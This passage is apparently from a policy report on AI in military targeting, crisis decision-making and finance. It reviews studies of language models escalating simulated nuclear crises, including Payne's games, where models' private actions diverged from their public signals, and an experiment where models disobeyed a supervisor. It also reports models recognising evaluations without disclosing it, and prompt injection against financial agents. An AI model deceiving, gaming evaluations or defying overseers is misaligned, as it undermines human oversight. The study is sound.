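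Now suppose the software improves to 99% precision. Only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 20% of them, leaving eight, which is still far fewer than 30. But if commanders use the better software to nominate 5,000 targets, 40 wrong ones get through.

### Which remedies work?

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but mixed. The West Point results suggest that preparation can help, but don't prove it. According to Hawley, the army changed its Patriot training after 2003. Instructors began to teach that the system could be wrong, and had trainees question its classifications and practise on incidents like those in Iraq. But the army did not lengthen the training much, and it moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Horowitz and Kahn's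 results also raise the possibility that a short course could teach people who know nothing about AI just enough to trust it too much.

Giving reviewers independent evidence has better support. The British inquiry judged that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had been able to see the wider air picture. But reviewers must also look at the evidence. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on the console in front of the officer who passed on the wrong one. The large screen showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its altitude, and the US Department of Defense inquiry recommended considering a design that included altitude. It might also help to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments.

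Simply adding an explanation from the AI may not help people catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs make people check an output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

A minimum review time would probably have saved the Tornado but might not have saved the airliner. The captain of the Vincennes rejected a recommendation to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and waited until it was about 10 miles away, but received more false reports in the meantime. Delay helps when better evidence is likely to arrive and the reviewer will see it. A minimum review time is a poor rule for missile defence, where the enemy sets the deadline, but waiting usually does much less harm before a planned strike on a building.

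An army could measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding known false nominations to the queue and having the software remove them before anyone could act on them. About 100 would be enough to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. After the Vincennes accident, Fogarty made a similar suggestion that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, but neither Fogarty's inquiry nor Hawley tested that. Reviewers might learn to recognise the fakes, so the planted errors would have to resemble the software's real mistakes.

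Records have helped investigators. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired its missiles, and only its data tapes showed that they were wrong. The Senate committee's draft would require similar records of how software selects targets. It is less clear whether reviewers make better decisions when they must write down their reasons. Pasting a standard sentence into every form would add work without making them think about the decision, so the reason should name evidence that did not come from the AI.

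### Testing the reviewers

Armies could test how well human approval works before relying on it. Serving officers and analysts would review targets nominated by a current AI system, in cases where the right answer was known. Researchers would randomly assign some to see the AI's answer first, some to decide for themselves first, and some to also get the raw intelligence. Other groups would work without AI, and the researchers would also score the AI working alone. The researchers would count correct targets that reviewers rejected as well as wrong ones they approved, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

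Such a trial would not need to be very large. To distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards, each group would need to see about 100 wrong nominations. At 95% precision that means about 2,000 nominations per group, which 50 officers could review in a day even at ten minutes each. At 99% precision each group would need about 10,000 nominations. These numbers would need to be somewhat higher because each officer would judge many cases. Some sessions should last a whole shift, since Patriot's operators had to cope with what one general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

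A trial cannot reproduce the fear and pressure of war, so armies would also have to audit real decisions. Investigators from outside the targeting unit could randomly sample approved strikes, some on AI-nominated targets and some not, and establish what was at each site. If they examined 300 strikes on AI-nominated targets and found no wrong targets, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. A high error rate in these strikes, but not in similar strikes without AI, would be strong evidence that human approval was failing.

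## Whether language models escalate simulated crises

A reviewer who approves an AI system's advice needs to know what kind of advice it tends to give. Researchers have studied this by having language models lead or advise countries in simulated conflicts. In most of these experiments, at least some models escalated the conflict, and some used nuclear weapons. But the results varied greatly with the model, the wording of the question and the rules of the simulation.

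### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game in which one language model played eight imaginary countries dealing with one another for 14 days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one starting peacefully, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times.

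The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model significantly reduced tensions over a game in any scenario, and in some games the score jumped by more than half in a single day without a predictable cause. Among the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without this training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

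Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so they could not show that people would have escalated less. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, the team had to respond after an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of experts playing the same game, which had no nuclear options.

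GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they only stated a team's decision, and came closer to the experts' level when they first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts when the discussions were long.

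The simulated advisers rarely disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their recommendations. This suggests that models would be poor at predicting how a particular foreign leader would act, although newer models may do better.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 more recent models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning ability did not remove the problem.

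### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, each model assessed the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it chose a public signal of its intended action and a private action that could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

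Payne could measure deception because the simulation separated each model's signals from its actions. Signals and actions matched about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. At low levels of conflict, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals. At higher levels, 60% to 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had signaled.

Payne also added random accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. The model that chose the action knew the change was accidental, but its opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

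The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

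At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and the level of threatening a strategic attack in 76%. These figures may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because the scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical use. A model that went straight to the threat would apparently count as having reached the tactical level even if it had used no nuclear weapons.

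Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and a single accident in each game escalated its choice to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 escalated further when games had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns, and 12 had one. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then began its nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before the deadline. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out.

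Payne cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. But testing GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have made it look much more cautious than it was.

The forecasts are relevant to Peters's proposal that planners use AI to predict an enemy's reactions. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000, and GPT-5.2's by 97. But models sometimes badly underestimated their opponents just before a deadline, when a correct forecast mattered most. The opponents were also language models, so accurate forecasts would not show that the models could predict people.

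### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses separate questions instead of a continuous game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that develops AI for the US government. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries from building them.

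The researchers varied which country made the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

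Payne's 95% differs from this partly because it counts whole games. The games averaged about 16 turns, with about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models, the rules, and the way earlier moves raise the tension.

The country being advised affected how often models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more than the added sentences did. Models made such recommendations in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by eight percentage points for DeepSeek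 and about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not significantly lower it for any model.

Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but models only slightly preferred particular positions, so the shuffling probably explains little of the disagreement.

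### Why inconsistency matters

A model can be aggressive or inconsistent without being both. For example, two models might each recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of their answers to 100 scenarios. The first always recommends it in the same 20 scenarios and never in the others, while the second has a 20% chance of recommending it each time it answers any of the scenarios.

| Chance in a randomly chosen scenario | Steady model | Erratic model |
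|---|---|---|
| One answer recommends a nuclear threat | 20% | 20% |
| Two officers ask the same question and get conflicting advice | 0% | 32% |
| At least one of five answers recommends a nuclear threat | 20% | 67% |
| Most of five answers recommend a nuclear threat | 20% | 6% |

Testers could find the steady model's 20 scenarios, and officers could learn to be careful with its advice there. A single test of the erratic model would usually produce a restrained answer, which would be a poor guide to what it would recommend in a real crisis. An officer who already favoured a nuclear threat could also keep asking the erratic model until it recommended one, with a two-in-three chance of getting that answer within five tries.

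As with warning software, taking the most common of several answers would help only with an erratic model. DeepSeek is partly erratic, since 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

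Language models also give inconsistent recommendations when they answer in their own words rather than through multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five earlier models this way, and the answers of all five varied by far more than phrasing. The models were more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because it left them fewer reasonable choices.

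Governments would also need to know how consistent people are. Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to human experts, who might disagree with one another or change their answers a month later.

### English, Japanese and a 50-word instruction

A model's advice can also depend on the language it uses. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

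When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was winning easily, the rates were 40% and 0%. The difference between the languages almost disappeared when its side was losing badly and could win only by launching, with rates of 97% and 90%.

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In the scenario where its side was winning easily, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when an English prompt told it to reason in English, but 37% of the time when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Even the instruction to reason in English had a large effect, since the model launched only 40% of the time without it.

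Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may lead models to think more about the victims, but could not examine the training data to check. In the English version of that scenario, with no added instruction about reasoning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. It wrote its reasoning and decision together, so this does not prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint.

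Switching to Japanese would not reliably prevent a launch. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning easily, it launched in 13% of runs in Japanese and 53% in English, but in French it launched every time. Allies who used the same model in different languages could therefore get opposite advice about the same crisis.

The wording of a prompt may also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. In a separate test, the score fell by 48% when they reduced the model's temperature from 1 to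 almost zero, which makes its output less random.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a high escalation score can depend on how people set up a model. But they tested only one small model, with ten games for each setting, and even with the instruction, the countries it played were more aggressive on the last day than on average over the game. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so they cannot distinguish useful restraint from giving in too easily.

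Lowering a model's temperature makes its repeated answers more alike, but its advice can still change when the prompt is reworded or translated. A user who can add an instruction to de-escalate can also remove it or add one that encourages escalation. An armed force that relied on such instructions would have to control who could change them and retest the model after every change.

### Do the games exaggerate the danger?

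Some of the escalation probably comes from the rules. In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the bigger the difference, the more it gained. A large enough lead won the game. The models never used any of the eight options that made concessions, which Payne finds alarming. But a concession would usually have cost them territory, so refusing was partly good strategy. In at least one scenario, a side was also told that its opportunity "may not come again". Touchent went further and told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win.

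Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules and prompts. For example, when GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. This is good evidence that the models have different tendencies, but it does not show how much any of them would escalate if the rules stopped rewarding escalation. Experiments with this kind of pressure are still useful, because a real government might also tell its software that losing was unacceptable.

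Fixed options can distort the results too. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects, often to combine listed options or attach conditions. Two reviewers compared these 40 alternatives with the model's most common original answer, and at least one reviewer found a match in 28 cases. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the original and four were more forceful. The fixed list seems to have exaggerated forcefulness somewhat, especially in arms control, where models that rejected the options proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

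Payne also points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so a government could accept all these results and still see no danger of a model launching a weapon. A model's advice can still sway the leaders who make the final decision, by shaping what they believe about a crisis or through automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. A model that often favoured nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal, even if no president followed its advice automatically. None of these experiments measured whether people followed a model's advice.

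Developers have also replaced most of the models tested, and the newest ones may behave differently. In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon, while GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every scenario and language. The games were too different to show that GPT-5.2 is more dangerous, but the results give no reason to assume that newer models are less likely to escalate. Several generations of models have been sensitive to wording and circumstances, so that sensitivity is a better guide to what to test next than any particular launch rate.

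### Models that suspect a test

A model's restraint in an experiment is reassuring only if it would behave the same way in real use. Anthropic has found that its Claude models sometimes recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect.

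The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. But the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so a researcher who read its written reasoning for signs of suspicion would miss most cases. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

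Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the most restrained models in Touchent's experiment. In English, it never launched when the sides were equal or when its own side was winning. But the prompt described the task as an academic simulation, so the result cannot show whether the model would be equally restrained if a military planner gave it real intelligence reports and it saw no sign of a test.

A model that knows it is being tested could also look more dangerous than it is, because a nuclear strike in a board game harms nobody. Touchent used the board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the world was simulated, but the models may have guessed this from the countries being named after colours.

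A test that overstates a model's aggression may lead an armed force to give up a useful tool, while one that understates it may leave officers to discover the aggression during a crisis.

### Experiments that would settle more

Payne has published the code for his game, so other researchers could change its rules one at a time. They could run every scenario with and without a deadline, and replace the scoring rule with one that heavily penalised both sides for any nuclear use. If models began to make concessions, the original rules probably caused much of the escalation. If they still used nuclear weapons before a deadline, the case against using models for crisis advice would be much stronger.

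The benchmark needs a human comparison, which Jensen and colleagues also recommend. Military officers and diplomats could answer the same scenarios twice, several weeks apart, once by choosing from the list and once by writing their own recommendation. Their answers would show whether the models threaten nuclear force unusually often, and whether agreement on 43% of prompts is low by human standards.

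To measure a language model's influence on decisions, researchers could give serving officers a simulated crisis and randomly assign them to decide alone, with a human adviser or with a language model. Some advisers of each kind would recommend a nuclear threat. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 10% rate of nuclear threats from a 20% rate would take about 200 independent decisions in each group. Each group would therefore need nearly as many people as Lamparth and colleagues recruited for their whole study, and more if officers decided in teams, because each team would make only one decision.

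An armed force should also test the exact system it plans to use, with its own documents, instructions and languages, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model. To check whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, staff could present the same crisis both as a labelled exercise and among ordinary planning work, with safeguards to keep the false reports away from real commanders. They would need to run each version many times, because a difference between two single answers might only reflect the model's usual inconsistency.

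## Whether automated financial systems fail together

Testing AI systems one at a time cannot show what happens when many of them react to one another. Financial markets have relied on interacting programs for decades, and US regulators have reconstructed two of their failures, from 2010 and 2012, almost second by second. Neither involved modern AI, but both show how the effects of a small fault or an ordinary order can grow faster than people can respond.

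### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. The regulators' joint report focuses on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Standing orders to buy it fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2.30 p.m., according to the edited summary of the report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

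At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. In the company's earlier sale of this size, staff entered some of the orders by hand, its programs took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

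High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so they soon started selling too. Between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. they reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts, but traded nearly 140,000 in the process. The fund's program set its selling rate according to trading volume, so their trading made it sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program's target would rise from 1,800 contracts a minute to 5,400.

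The price fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Few other buyers then remained, and the fast traders mostly traded contracts with each other. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing orders to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

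At 28 seconds past 2.45, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and that the exchange then reopened with an auction. Buyers came back and the price began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2.51.

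A second crisis, in individual shares, outlasted the first. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so staff could check for bad data or a disaster they had not heard about. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but so many firms paused, cut back or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them.

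Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-Mini trade over four days and found that the fast traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the days before. Together with other short-term dealers, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. A market can therefore crash without any program malfunctioning or changing its behaviour. The fund was not the only cause, since its program accounted for about 35,000 of the more than 80,000 net contracts sold between 2.32 and 2.45 by investors other than the short-term dealers.

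### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares, had a fault in its own software. To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012, Knight updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

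The software still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The 2012 update was meant to replace Power Peg with a new function turned on by the same switch.

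A technician copying the update missed one of Knight's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders. Staff could see a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

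Engineers then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight stopped the orders 45 minutes after the open. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. It later paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

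Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when staff left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Test data had reached NORAD's screens in a similar way in 1979. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### What would carry over to AI

Modern AI might have prevented parts of both failures. A language model reading staff e-mail could have flagged 97 messages about a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier. An AI agent told to sell without driving down the price would probably have slowed its selling as buyers left.

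Other parts of the problem would remain. The fund's program followed trading volume, which usually indicates how much a market can absorb but was badly misleading that afternoon. An AI system can also learn to rely on a measure that works on ordinary days and fails in a crisis, and its owner may find this harder to spot than a 9% rule written in the program. Knight's engineers could in principle find and delete the faulty code, but a trained model usually has no single faulty line to remove.

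Engineers might also repeat Knight's mistake of going back to an earlier version in an emergency. If a bank's AI agent began to misbehave after an update, they might naturally restore the old model. That could bring back a fault that the update had fixed, or give the old model permissions that nobody had tested it with.

### Programs that learn to act alike

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed rules that people had written. A reinforcement learning program instead tries many actions and comes to prefer those that have brought high rewards. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a July 2025 paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether such programs would compete with one another in a simulated market.

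Each program played a speculator with private information about what an asset was worth. When speculators compete, they trade heavily on this information, which moves the price towards the asset's true value and reduces their profits. These programs instead learned to trade less heavily, which kept their profits above the competitive level, and they did so without communicating.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value, the programs learned to punish one another for trading too aggressively. If the price suggested that one of them had done so, the others traded aggressively too, which removed the first program's gain. Under other conditions, the cause was a shared flaw in learning. A program that lost money on an aggressive strategy through bad luck would drop the strategy for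 good. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all ended up too cautious.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, which matters in law but less for financial stability. Programs at separate firms can settle on the same behaviour without any connection between the firms, and a regulator who searched the firms' messages for evidence of coordination would find none. Still, holding back on trades to protect profits is different from a crash, and the result comes from a simulated market.

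*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which the European Central Bank published in May, describes a simulation closer to a crash. AI investors decided whether to keep their money in a mutual fund or take it out. If economic conditions were bad enough, the fund would fail whatever the investors did. If conditions were good enough, it could survive even if everyone left. In between, it made sense for an investor to stay only if the others stayed.

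Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when conditions were good. The researchers call the cause the "hot stove effect", after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on any stove again.

Suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Staying pays 1.8 on average. But a program that got nothing the first time it stayed would value staying at zero and switch to leaving. Unless it kept experimenting, it would never correct that estimate. If every investor learns this way, a few bad results can lead all of them to abandon a healthy fund.

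The language models never left when conditions were good. In the middle range, identical models with the same instructions made different choices, because some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that they would leave. When the researchers gave each model its own imprecise information about economic conditions, the models' predictions became more alike and they took the same action. That makes them more predictable, but it steadies the fund only if they all stay. The private information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

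These experiments show that the type of AI can matter as much as the state of the economy, but not how often real trading systems would rush to sell. A trading firm would test a program before using it and would probably reject one that sold healthy assets for no reason. The simulation also left out human managers and emergency lending by a central bank.

### The Bank of England's herding tests

The Bank of England's main experiment on herding is Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank runs it with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and had announced no results by early December. In October, the Bank of England was also considering a stress test of AI's effects on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

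Officials have since become more worried. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). But this is a warning about what might happen, and the committee still believes that the most important financial functions make only limited use of agents.

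The Bank's latest survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, supports that judgement. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% gave them conditional autonomy and 2% gave them broad autonomy. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the number of firms at 105, so 2% is about two firms.

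### Ten firms and one model

A small example shows why regulators worry about firms using the same model. Suppose that on any day of market stress, a model has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its firm should sell everything. The market can absorb sales by three of its ten firms, but prices collapse if four or more sell at once.

| Arrangement | Average number of firms selling by mistake | Chance that prices collapse | Chance that all ten sell |
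|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms with independent models | 0.5 | 0.1% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Five models, each used by two firms | 0.5 | 2.3% | About 1 in 3 million |
| Two models, each used by five firms | 0.5 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| One model used by all ten firms | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

Each firm has a 5% chance of a mistake in every row, so a regulator who checked the firms one at a time would see no difference between the arrangements. But a collapse is about 50 times as likely when all ten share a model as when each has its own.

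Adding a second supplier can make a collapse more likely. If five firms use one model and five use another, a mistake by either model is enough to bring prices down, although the collapse will usually involve only half the firms. Using different models reduces the chance of a collapse when no single model controls more sales than the market can absorb.

The example exaggerates the danger by assuming that firms with the same model always make the same mistake. Anand and colleagues' identical language models often disagreed, and firms would also give their models different instructions and data. But the example also understates the danger, because models from different suppliers may have learned from much of the same text and market history. Ten separate models could therefore still share some mistakes.

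### When a supplier stops working

Firms that depend on the same supplier can also fail together if its service stops. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is making the financial system more interconnected through shared technology and providers. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank also cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on one provider of critical software.

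An outage of a shared AI model could resemble the second crisis of the May 2010 flash crash, when trading firms' own systems paused and left some shares with almost no buyers. If many firms traded through one supplier's model, an outage would remove them all from the market at once, without any of them choosing to withdraw. A bank that used the same model to detect fraud might have to block genuine payments or let suspicious ones through.

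Governments can also interrupt a service, as happened in June 2026 when a US export directive cut off European users of American AI. This is harder to plan for than a technical fault. A second supplier can protect a bank against a broken data centre, but if both suppliers are American, one government decision could remove both. A European bank would need a backup outside US control, such as a model it could run on its own computers, and would have to test it regularly on real work.

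Britain and the EU designed their supervision regimes mainly for suppliers that fail or are careless. Regulators can ask whether a company has spare capacity and good security, but they cannot make a foreign government allow the service. In April 2026 a Treasury minister said Britain's first decisions on which companies to supervise should come before the end of the year, CNA reported.

### Attacks through shared AI tools

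Attackers can turn a firm's AI tools against it, for example by hiding instructions in text that an AI agent reads. If many firms bought their agents from the same supplier, a trick that worked on one agent might work on all of them before the supplier could fix the flaw, and the thefts could begin within minutes of one another. Limits on what each agent can transfer would reduce each firm's losses but would not prevent simultaneous attacks.

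### Do variety and automatic halts help?

Defenders of automated markets can point to how quickly prices recovered in 2010. A five-second pause brought buyers back to the E-Mini, and about 98% of the shares traded in the worst 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price. Anand and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers.

The effect of a pause that same afternoon depended on who paused. The exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for everyone, so nobody lost by waiting and new orders could build up on both sides. When individual firms paused their own systems, trading continued without them and prices in some shares became absurd. A rule requiring every firm to switch off its AI when prices fell sharply could therefore make a crash worse, unless the exchange halted trading at the same moment.

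A halt in one market may also leave another unprotected. Some shares were still falling while the futures price was recovering. The rules since introduced for individual shares solve much of this problem, but no exchange can pause a run on a bank or a rush to leave a mutual fund. Fund managers can sometimes suspend withdrawals, though investors who expect this have a reason to leave early. Market halts would not have saved Knight either. It needed a limit that cut off its own system, because its losses came from its own orders, most of which did not move the wider market much.

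Simulations give good support to the case for variety among models. Language models that disagreed about a fund did not all abandon it, while reinforcement learners that had learned the same lesson did. But competition can reduce variety. If one model trades better than the rest, firms will want to buy it, and each firm's choice will be reasonable on its own. Regulators could require the largest firms to show that they do not all depend on one model, but this would force some of them to use a worse one.

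Automatic halts defend well against a sudden fall in prices on an exchange but poorly against withdrawals, supplier outages and theft, which are the failures that AI agents seem most likely to speed up.

### From markets to armed forces

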